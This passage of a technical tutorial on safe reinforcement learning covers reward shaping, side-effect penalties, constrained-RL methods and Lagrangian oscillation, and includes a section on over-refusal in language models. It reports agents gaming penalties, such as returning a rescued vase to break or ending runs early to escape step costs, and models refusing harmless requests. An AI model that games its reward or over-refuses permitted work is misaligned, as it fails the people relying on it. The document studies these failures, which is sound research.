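$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

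The shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the same potential, with the same discount, when the agent leaves. These terms cancel, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. In an endless run, the last term shrinks to 0 if the potentials are bounded. The shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy that starts from s₀, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999. If runs end, the designer should set the potential of every final state to 0, because otherwise the last term can favour one ending over another.

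At the junction, the designer could set the potential to 0 at the junction and on A and B, to 5, 10 and 15 after the first three penalised steps, and to 20 in the safe area. The robot's rewards on the penalised route then change as follows:

| | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step | Each later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Reward with shaping | +3.75 | +3.50 | +3.25 | +3.00 | 0 |

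Both rows have a discounted sum of 12.6, but with shaping, the rewards come during the crossing. A robot that tries the route for the first time receives more at each step than the 0.5 it would get on A. It can't collect the extra reward by walking back and forth, because if it turns back after two steps, the return to the junction subtracts 10, which, after discounting, exactly cancels the shaping rewards from those steps.

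To use this potential, the designer must know roughly where the safe area is. A bad guess doesn't change the best policy, but it can slow learning by leading the robot in the wrong direction.

### Penalties that the agent gets back

A negative potential works like a penalty that the agent gets back later. If the rough floor has a potential of −10 and everything else has 0, stepping onto the floor subtracts 9.5, each of the next two steps on it adds 0.5, and stepping off adds 10. With discounting, these four amounts sum to exactly 0, so the penalised route is still worth 12.6, and it would be worth the same with a potential of −1,000.

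However, a penalty of this kind also fails to discourage lasting harm. If the robot stays on the rough floor for ever, the additions of 0.5 eventually make up for the initial 9.5. Other arrangements treat brief and lasting violations differently:

| Penalty for the rough floor | Cost of a four-step crossing | Cost of staying for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.7 on entry, never returned | 3.7 | 3.7 |
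| 1 at every step | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 on entry, returned on arrival in the safe area | 3.7 | 20 |

The last two rows are equivalent for any length of stay. With a discount factor of 0.95, getting 20 back one step later lowers the robot's discounted return by as much as a penalty of 1 for that step. The limit on the penalty size therefore applies to deposits too. The robot stops crossing when the deposit is above about 34, just as it does when the penalty per step is above 1.7.

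A designer who wants to allow a crossing but discourage a permanent stay can use either of these two. The penalty for a failure that ends the run must be permanent, because the risk of losing that amount for good makes the agent avoid such failures.

### Penalties for side effects

Some designers don't know in advance which disturbances to penalise, so they penalise any change the agent makes to its environment. The agent may have to disturb something to reach its goal, so the question of brief versus lasting harm arises here too.

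Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the design of such a penalty into two choices. The designer chooses a *baseline*, which is a state to compare the present one with, and a measure of the difference. Their own measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

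Here s′ₜ is the baseline state, and R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x. In a predictable environment, R(x; y) is a discount factor raised to the number of steps on the shortest path from x to y, or 0 if there is no path. At each step, the agent loses reward equal to the difference multiplied by a weight β.

They compared three baselines. The *starting-state* baseline is the state in which the run began. The *inaction* baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

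The Vase test shows the consequences for a reversible disturbance. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. A run lasts 20 steps, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt.

- **The penalty applies repeatedly.** Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a disturbance at every later step. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break.
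- **The penalty applies once.** Under the stepwise baseline, only the act of taking the vase off counts. At the next step, the comparison also contains a vase standing safely beside the belt. The agent left it there.
- **The penalty never applies.** Without discounting, reachability depends only on whether a path exists. The agent could still put the vase back, so it had lost no options. It left the vase safe even under the inaction baseline.

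The third case depends on the measure as well as the baseline. A measure that counts both gains and losses in reachability penalised the rescue even without discounting, and the agent put the vase back.

The starting-state baseline did well with the vase but failed in another test, in which a person is about to eat a sushi dish from a conveyor belt. Eating the dish would make the starting state unreachable, so with relative reachability the agent took it off the belt before the person could eat it.

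Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used a different measure called *attainable utility preservation*. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how much the agent could earn under them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

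Qᵢ is the value of an action under auxiliary reward i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the penalty weight. When Turner and colleagues repeated the vase test with this measure, the agent rescued the vase and left it alone with the stepwise baseline, but put it back with the inaction baseline.

The right baseline for a penalised route depends on whether the agent should undo the disturbance. Suppose the robot has to push a pallet aside to cross, which carries a weighted penalty of 1. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty recurs at each step while the pallet is out of place, so the robot has a reason to put it back. The discounted total is 3.7 if the pallet is out of place for four steps and 20 if it stays there for ever. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a single penalty of 1 if it leaves the pallet there, and usually a second penalty if it puts the pallet back. This discourages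 the robot from undoing its changes, which is desirable when it has rescued a vase but not when the pallet blocks an emergency exit.

The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Both papers deal with this by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing further, with and without its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues mention another limitation, which is that reachability takes into account the number of steps in a path but not the penalties along it. A safe area beyond four steps of rough floor therefore counts as just as reachable as one beyond four steps of smooth floor.

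The weight of a side-effect penalty also has an upper limit. In most of the tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The agent can earn nothing more under any auxiliary reward, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ, where λ is the weight. The agent still gains 0.33 at their default weight of 0.67, but it never finishes the task if the weight is above 1. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the original method has no principled way to choose λ. They instead adjust it during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one.

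There may be no good fixed penalty weight. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of side-effect penalties in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds with living patterns that are easy to disrupt. In the pattern-removal task, small weights made little difference to safety or performance. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell close to zero only after the agents had given up their reward. Between these two ranges, the agents did badly on both safety and performance.

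## How penalties teach agents to do nothing

The SafeLife agents that gave up their reward may have been responding to a penalty that was too large. An agent can also end up doing nothing even when the task is well worth its risk. Early penalties make it overestimate the risk, and it then stops collecting the experience that would correct the estimate.

### Why too much caution lasts

Suppose a robot can either attempt a task or stand still. A successful attempt gives a reward of 10, a failure subtracts 50, and standing still gives 0. If one attempt in ten fails, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the robot should keep trying. It should stand still only if the chance of failure is above one in six.

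The robot now makes ten attempts, estimates the risk from them, and from then on always chooses the option that looks better. If at least two of the ten attempts fail, which has a 26% chance of happening, the robot estimates the risk at 20% or more, values an attempt at −2 or less, and stands still from then on. If exactly two attempts failed, three more successes would bring the estimate below one in six, but the robot never makes those attempts.

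An agent that underestimates a risk tends to correct its estimate. A robot that saw no failures in its first ten attempts keeps trying and soon sees some. Overestimates therefore last longer, even if both errors are equally common at first.

A larger penalty makes this worse. If a failure subtracts 1,000, a single failure in the first ten attempts is enough to stop the robot, even if the true risk is one in 10,000. It would then need 92 successes in a row to start trying again. If it makes an attempt in only 5% of its decisions, that takes about 1,840 decisions.

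The problem is worse in practice because an untrained agent acts almost at random. It fails more often than a trained agent would, so its early experience overstates the task's risk for a competent policy. A neural network can also spread the effect of a penalty to safe states.

### An agent that paces near its start

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Island Navigation, a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. Entering the water carries a penalty and ends the run. The only reward is at the goal, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers picked one of four layouts at random for each run, so that the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a single path.

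A DQN agent explored the island at first, but then settled into moving back and forth between two or three cells near its start and failed to reach the goal consistently. The environment has no action for staying in place, so this is as close as the agent can get to standing still. The agent had come to assign low values to all cells, including those far from the water. When Mani and colleagues added each cell's distance from the nearest water to the agent's input, it assigned low values to the risky cells and high values to the safe ones, explored more of the island and learned the best policy.

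A limit on cost can have the same effect as a penalty. In another task, a simulated hand with 24 joints has to turn a pen without dropping it. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per run, so a cost limit of 0.01 allows about one drop in a hundred runs. Mani and colleagues trained the hand with CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often and became worse at the task. At 0.01, it learned nothing about turning the pen and stopped moving.

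A skilled hand might well drop the pen less than once in a hundred runs. But the limit applied from the start of training, when the agent could hardly move its fingers without dropping the pen. The researchers set the limit at 0.1 for their main experiments. Designers can also start with a loose limit and tighten it later.

### Too little data, or a network that no longer learns

Mani and colleagues attribute this behaviour partly to *primacy bias*. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) use this term in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In their most extreme test, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of normal training.

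A second test showed that the robot's data weren't the problem. The researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to an agent with fresh networks, which quickly came close to the best possible performance. They propose periodically resetting some or all of the network's parameters while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the typical score of soft actor-critic from 501 to 656.

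Resetting the network wouldn't help the robot that stands still after two failures, because a fresh network trained on the same ten attempts would reach the same conclusion. Resets help when the agent has useful experience that its network can't learn from, but they can't supply experience the agent never collected. When Mani and colleagues reset a DQN agent, its performance didn't improve significantly, and it failed significantly more often during training, probably because it had to relearn what to avoid after each reset.

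The cause of primacy bias is also less clear than it seemed in 2022. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work has moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards measurable changes in the network, such as units that no longer respond to any input and parameters that keep growing.

### Predicting the steps to the next violation

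The distance to the water helped the agent on the island, but a designer usually can't supply such a measure. Mani and colleagues therefore train a *steps-to-cost* model to estimate it. After each run, they label every state with the number of actions the agent took from that state to reach an unsafe one. If the agent enters the water on its sixth step, the six states before that get the labels 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the agent never reaches an unsafe state, every state in the run gets the highest label, which was 40 or 80 steps in their experiments.

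A network learns to predict these labels from the state. It outputs a probability for each range of distances, and the agent receives these probabilities as part of its input. The method leaves the rewards and the cost limit unchanged. It is meant to help the agent tell risky states from safe ones, so that the agent doesn't generalize an early penalty to all states.

The model can be added to most learning algorithms. With CPO, the averages over five repeats were:

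| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with steps-to-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turning a pen | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 9% | 47% |
| | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | Return | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| | Cost per 100 training steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | Return | 0.9 | 2.2 |
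| | Cost per 100 training steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |

Mani and colleagues also tested three other constrained algorithms on the same tasks. In all 16 combinations of algorithm and task, the model improved average performance and reduced violations during training. But the results varied a lot between repeats. The 47% success rate in driving had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so some agents probably still drove badly.

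CPO performed no better when the researchers gave it only the predicted probability that its current policy would enter an unsafe state, probably because its cost critic already contains that information. A predicted distribution over distances did improve performance, and it helped more when the model learned from older policies as well as the current one.

None of these tasks requires the agent to commit a violation to reach safety, and the model is poorly suited to tasks that do. It predicts how soon the next violation will occur but not what follows, so it can't distinguish the rough floor at the junction from permanent danger. The model should make an agent more willing to walk beside the water, but there is no evidence that it makes an agent more willing to wade through it.

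Mani and colleagues mention a related limitation. An agent at the start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state is already certain to fail, but the model rates the starting state as safe because the unsafe one is so many steps away.

### GuardedMaze

In GuardedMaze, every route to the goal has a cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) adapted the maze from earlier work to test whether a cautious agent would take a path with a certain but acceptable cost.

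The agent starts at a random position in the lower left of the maze. A short path leads through a block where a guard may be standing. The cost of passing is 2 if there is no guard and 20 if there is one. The guard is randomly present or absent in each run, and the agent can't see which. A longer path leads through a different block that always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5.

The agent receives −1 for each of its first 32 steps, nothing for later steps, and 16 at the goal, where the run ends. Otherwise the run ends after 100 steps. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore gets −32, compared with at least −16 for one that does. Reward clearly favours reaching the goal, and the short path has the highest return. The costs are:

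| | Average cost, guard in 15% of runs | Average cost, guard in 10% of runs | Average of the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long path | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary CMDP applies the limit to the average over all runs, so the short path is allowed and is the best choice. If the limit applies instead to the average of the worst 5% of runs, only the long path reaches the goal within the limit.

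McCarthy and colleagues compared three algorithms based on soft actor-critic. The risk-neutral one limits the average cost. WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) learns the whole distribution of future cost and limits the average of the worst 5%. ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic) is WCSAC with a different way of exploring. Each algorithm had ten repeats of 500,000 steps at each guard probability:

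| Guard probability | Algorithm | Repeats that settled on the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Risk-neutral | 0% | – |
| 0.15 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | Risk-neutral | 0% | – |
| 0.10 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

The risk-neutral agent took the short path every time, as it should under its own limit. When WCSAC failed, it got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path and therefore explored it too little. The long path has a cost of 4 and the limit is 5, so overestimating the cost by more than 1 makes the path look forbidden.

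ORAC's main advantage is that it gets stuck less often. Across both guard probabilities, it found the long path in 18 of 20 repeats and WCSAC in 9, which would be unlikely by chance. With only ten repeats at each probability, the difference at either one could still be partly luck. The evidence that ORAC learns faster is weaker, because the averages count each failed repeat as 500,000 steps. Without the failures, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps at a guard probability of 0.15 and ORAC needed 230,000. At 0.10, WCSAC needed about 250,000 and ORAC about 204,000.

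### How ORAC explores

ORAC trains several critics for reward and several for cost, and it treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. When it explores, it raises its estimate of reward and lowers its estimate of cost accordingly:

$$\hat{Q}_R = \mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R, \qquad \hat{Q}_C = \mu_C - \beta_C\,\sigma_C$$

Here μ is the average of the critics' estimates and σ is their standard deviation. The settings β_R and β_C were 3 and 2 in the maze. The cost estimate refers to the worst runs, as in WCSAC. ORAC then adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ according to how far this estimate is from the cost limit c:

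$$\bar{\lambda} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (c - \hat{Q}_C)\big)$$

Finally, ORAC shifts the action it was about to take in the direction that increases $\hat{Q}_R - \bar{\lambda}\,\hat{Q}_C$. The maximum shift shrinks to zero during training. ORAC uses the shifted actions only to collect data, and it updates its actual policy from those data in the same way as WCSAC.

Suppose λ is 3 and two critics estimate the cost of the long path at 4 and 10. Their average is 7, which is above the limit of 5, so a learner that uses the average is discouraged from taking the path. The standard deviation is 3, so ORAC's estimate is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. This is 4 below the limit, so the adjusted multiplier falls to 0, and the agent explores as if the path had no cost. If both critics estimate 7, ORAC's estimate remains 7 and the multiplier rises to 5. ORAC can therefore correct an overestimate only if its critics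 disagree. The critics all learn from the same experience and differ only in their starting parameters, so they may share an error.

ORAC is optimistic about cost as well as reward. Its caution comes only from the limit on the worst runs, which it applies to cost estimates it has already lowered. In a deadly area that ORAC hasn't explored, the critics' estimates are likely to differ, and that difference may lead ORAC to go there. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at the end of training.

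In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze and didn't explore the long path enough, so the researchers added a bonus of 1 in that corner to encourage them to explore the path. The comparison between the algorithms is still fair if they all had the bonus, but the success rates might have been lower without it.

ORAC's advantage was smaller in more ordinary tasks. When a point robot had to reach a goal, ORAC's average reward was 34.2 and WCSAC's was 33.8, a difference within the variation between repeats. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC's reward was somewhat better (−1,299 compared with −1,418), and both algorithms stayed within the cost limit.

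### Ending the run to escape penalties

An agent has a reason to stand still when only failures carry a penalty. If every step carries one, the agent can do better by ending the run as soon as possible, even by failing. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.95, continuing forever has a value of −20. An agent with no prospect of reward will therefore choose a failure that ends the run if the failure penalty is below 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 100.

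Using only penalties can also make the robot avoid the penalised route. Suppose the designer removes the reward of 1 per step in the safe area at the junction, so that it gives 0 instead. Crossing the rough floor is then worth −3.7. If the robot can drive off a ledge at once for a penalty of 3, driving off gives a higher return than crossing. Restoring the reward makes crossing worth 12.6 again, and the robot does better to cross.

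*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment and receives no reward after it dies. If all its rewards are negative and bounded, and some action leads to certain death, the agent takes such an action. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids certain death. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore make an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 seek death instead of avoiding it. In runs that never end, this subtraction would not change which policy is best.

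Learning programs can have the same bias by accident. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, points out that many programs that learn by imitation wrongly assign a value of 0 to the end of a run. Ending early then looks good if the learned rewards are negative and bad if they are positive. In one test, the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the run early. Every step gives +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so a program with a fixed bias does well on one version and badly on the other.

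*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both effects in small grid worlds. With only positive rewards, every run lasted until the time limit without the agent finishing the task. With only negative rewards, agents did well if completing the task was the only way to end a run. In a task with several possible endings, negative rewards led to shorter runs but less frequent success than rewards of mixed sign. A short run is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to reach safety quickly, unless the designer also checks how the run ended.

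### Refusal in language models

If training penalises a language model for harmful answers but not for refusals, the model can avoid the penalty by refusing to answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason before it answers. Early runs used only harmful prompts and rewarded answers that a moderation tool rated as harmless, so a refusal, an irrelevant reply and a blank reply could all earn full reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

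Refusing harmless prompts is called *over-refusal*. Kim and colleagues reduced it by adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness, so that refusing them was no longer a good choice. When they varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, a higher share made the model safer but also made it refuse more. Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

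The choice of harmless prompts matters because a model can learn to refuse requests over words that merely tend to appear in harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are ordinary terms in database programming. The paper extracts such triggers from the harmful training data and builds harmless prompts around them. In a test with Llama 2, training with these prompts led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than training with a general set of harmless prompts. This kind of mistaken refusal resembles the problem on the island, where penalties for entering the water lowered the agent's estimates for dry land.

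Another remedy is to change what counts as a good response to a risky request. OpenAI's *safe-completion* training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, gives each response a score h for helpfulness and a score s for safety, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer without dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A complete answer with a severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. The model can also earn a high helpfulness score by explaining why it refuses and suggesting a safe alternative. A bare refusal still carries no penalty, but it no longer earns the highest reward.

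Multiplying helpfulness by safety lowers the reward for a harmful answer but doesn't rule it out. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation and a safety score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7, which beats the 0.6 for a safe, general answer. How strict the training is therefore depends on how much the safety score drops in borderline cases.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training, and they also compared two released models, o3 (refusal training) and GPT-5 (safe completions). Human reviewers judged pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour:

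| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The controlled test is the better evidence, since o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. In a separate automatic evaluation on about 9,000 prompts, safe completions raised helpfulness slightly on harmless requests and by more than one point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious ones. The larger gain is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. It doesn't mean that over-refusal fell by that much, because many of those requests should be refused. All of these results come from the company that developed the method.

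Constrained training is a third option. Yuan and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that treats harm as a separate cost with a Lagrange multiplier, as in a CMDP. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.) A model that refuses everything always meets the constraint, so the reward for helpfulness has to discourage over-refusal.

The comparison between a refusing model and a robot that stands still is an inference, and it has limits. Unlike the agent on the island, the model can't avoid the situations that would correct it, because the trainer chooses the prompts in this kind of training. It can only stop producing the answers that would earn a reward in those situations. Refusing is also often correct, while pacing near the start never solves the island task. Over-refusal has causes other than the learning algorithm, too.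 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that blaming the training method is inaccurate, because developers' data guidelines helped determine how cautious the models became. It adds that such refusals have become less prominent over time.

The closest counterpart to a penalised route is a model that considers harmful content in its reasoning and then gives a safe answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that their reasoning rarely included harmful content. When it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar see this as a lack of exploration that contributes to over-refusal, but the test prompts were clearly harmful, and a model should usually refuse such prompts.

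Kim and Kumar therefore trained a model with two opposing rewards, one for harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and one for safety in the final answer. When they applied the sum of both rewards to the whole output, the reasoning became more harmful than necessary, and answers to harmless requests became less helpful. Training became stable only when each reward applied to its own part of the output, which is a form of credit assignment. They report that the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its class and size. Unlike the robot on the rough floor, this model received a reward for the risky steps, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn to take them if they were penalised.

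## Cost budgets: how much temporary penalty is allowed

With a cost budget, a designer can specify directly how much temporary harm is acceptable, and the robot can use that amount where it gains the most reward. The calculations below use the junction with version A as the alternative and a discount factor of 0.95. Each step on the rough floor has a cost of 1 and no longer reduces the reward.

### What a budget buys

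Crossing has a return of 16.29 and a cost of 3.71, and A has a return of 10 and no cost. Crossing therefore gains 6.29 in return for 3.71 in cost, or about 1.70 per unit. If each unit of cost has a price λ, the robot should cross when λ is below 1.70 and take A when it is above. (This matches the largest penalty per step at which the robot still crosses.)

Now suppose the budget is 2. Crossing in every run has an expected cost of 3.71, almost twice the budget. But a CMDP limits only the expected cost, so the robot can cross in some runs and take A in the others. The best such policy crosses with probability 2/3.71, or 0.54, and has an expected return of 13.4. A policy that chooses at random between courses of action is a *mixed policy*.

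The robot should toss its coin only once, at the junction. Suppose it instead decides again before each penalised step, with the same probability of continuing each time, and can retreat to A as before. To keep its expected cost at 2, it must continue with probability 0.76. It then completes the crossing in only 34% of runs and uses the rest of its budget on crossings it abandons, so its return falls to 11.5. Many learned policies choose at random at every step, so they can waste their budget in this way.

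The result is different if the limit has to hold in every run:

| Budget | Limit on the average: chance of crossing | Return | Limit in every run: chance of crossing | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 11.7 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 13.4 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 15.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 16.3 | 1 | 16.3 |

If the budget limits the average over runs, each extra unit adds 1.70 to the return until the budget is large enough for the robot to cross every time. A budget that must hold in every run adds nothing to the return until it reaches 3.71, so the designer has to know roughly how much of the budget a crossing uses.

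With an average budget of 2, about 539 of every 1,000 runs incur a cost of 3.71 and the other 461 incur none. That may be fine for wear on a fleet's wheels, since the operator pays for the total. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives examples where it isn't: a plane that lands safely with a probability of 0.99 may not be safe enough, and a car that stays in its lane only on average could cause a catastrophe.

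### Why the multiplier swings

The designer usually doesn't know the price of 1.70 in advance. *Primal-dual* algorithms search for it by adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ while the policy learns. They work with the function

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and d the budget. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost.
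2. Change the policy to increase L, which amounts to ordinary learning with a reward of r − λc at each step.
3. Add α(J_C − d) to λ, where α is a step size, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this process can oscillate, and that the policy violates its constraints if the multiplier reacts too slowly.

Suppose the budget is 2, α is 0.1, λ starts at 0 and the robot always switches immediately to the better route. While it crosses, its cost is 1.71 over the budget, so λ rises by 0.17 per update. After ten updates λ is 1.71, just above the value at which the routes tie, and the robot switches to A. Its cost is now 2 under the budget, so λ falls to 1.51 and the robot crosses again.

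This switching never stops. In the long run the robot crosses in 54% of updates, which is the right proportion, but the policy at each update either always crosses or never does. If the designer keeps the last policy, the robot either exceeds the budget or uses none of it. Even at the exact tie, L is the same for crossing, for A and for any mixture of the two, so optimising L does not favour crossing with probability 0.54.

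A learner that changes its policy gradually has wider swings. Suppose each update changes the chance of crossing by 0.05 times the current advantage of crossing, which is 6.29 − 3.71λ. If the chance starts at 0.5 and λ at 0, training goes like this:

| Update | Multiplier | Chance of crossing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| 18 | 2.50 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| 22 | 2.05 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
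| 25 | 1.45 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| 38 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 3.7 |

By update 12 the multiplier is above the tie, but the robot still crosses every time and doesn't stop completely until update 22. By then the multiplier is so high that it takes several more updates to fall back below the tie. The cycle takes 26 updates and has an average cost of 2, so the policy would appear to meet its budget in a log that shows only the average over training.

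*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the lag using control theory. The multiplier is the step size times the sum of how far past costs were over or under budget. Engineers call this an *integral controller*. It reacts slowly because old errors stay in the sum until new ones cancel them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as widely recognised even in methods with a single multiplier. It adds that using a neural network to give each state its own multiplier makes the swings worse, partly because the network can spread a high multiplier from a hazard to safe states nearby.

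### Ways to steady it

In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed one remedy, a *PID controller*. It adds to the integral a proportional term for the current excess over the budget and a derivative term for how fast the cost is changing. Adding only the proportional term, set to 0.5 times the excess, steadies the gradual learner above. From update 15 on, its chance of crossing stays between 0.48 and 0.58. But if the factor is 5, the learner overcorrects at each update and never settles. Zhang and colleagues also criticise PID methods as highly sensitive to these settings.

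Their own method, ADRC (active disturbance rejection control), also estimates how much noise and the changing policy each contribute to the change in cost, and corrects the multiplier accordingly. They report that it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%, with competitive rewards.

Another remedy is the *augmented Lagrangian*, which also subtracts a multiple of the squared gap between cost and budget. At the tie, the other terms add up to the same value for every mixture, so the squared term makes a crossing probability of 0.54 the best choice. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares the standard and augmented Lagrangians for policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. With the augmented form, the multiplier swung less and the policy met the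 safety limit sooner.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, don't adjust a multiplier at all. Their method, IP3O, subtracts a fixed weight η times a function of the excess x = J_C − d:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

(Here α sets the shape of the curve and is not the step size.) Below the budget, f is negative, so the agent receives a bonus of at most ηα for staying under. As the policy approaches its budget, the penalty added by each extra unit of cost rises smoothly from almost 0 to η.

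At the junction, the policy settles where the penalty for each extra unit of expected cost reaches 1.70. With η at 3 and a budget of 2, the expected cost settles at 1.94 when α is 0.1, 1.71 when α is 0.5 and 1.43 when α is 1. A larger α leaves more room for errors in the cost estimate but uses less of the budget. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that their method has the same solution as the original constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the best multiplier. In this example, the two solutions match only when η is exactly 1.70. A larger η leaves some of the budget unused, and with a smaller η the robot always crosses.

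They tested IP3O on three sets of simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, against eight constrained methods:

- **Running robots with a speed limit (α = 0.5).** IP3O stayed within the limit and had the highest returns among the methods that did.
- **Navigation around hazards (α = 0.1).** It often exceeded the limit but earned high rewards.
- **Circling and gathering tasks (α = 1).** It kept to the limit best, except for a very small excess in one task, and gave up some reward. Most of the other methods never became consistently safe, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to oscillation near the limit.

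The results suggest that a smooth penalty helps, but α differed between the three sets, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

### A policy that knows what it has spent

The methods so far adjust the price of cost between updates. During a run, their policies usually don't know how much of the budget they have already used. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget z to the state, much as the method by Jiang and colleagues adds the accumulated cost. It starts at z₀ = d and changes at each step according to

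$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

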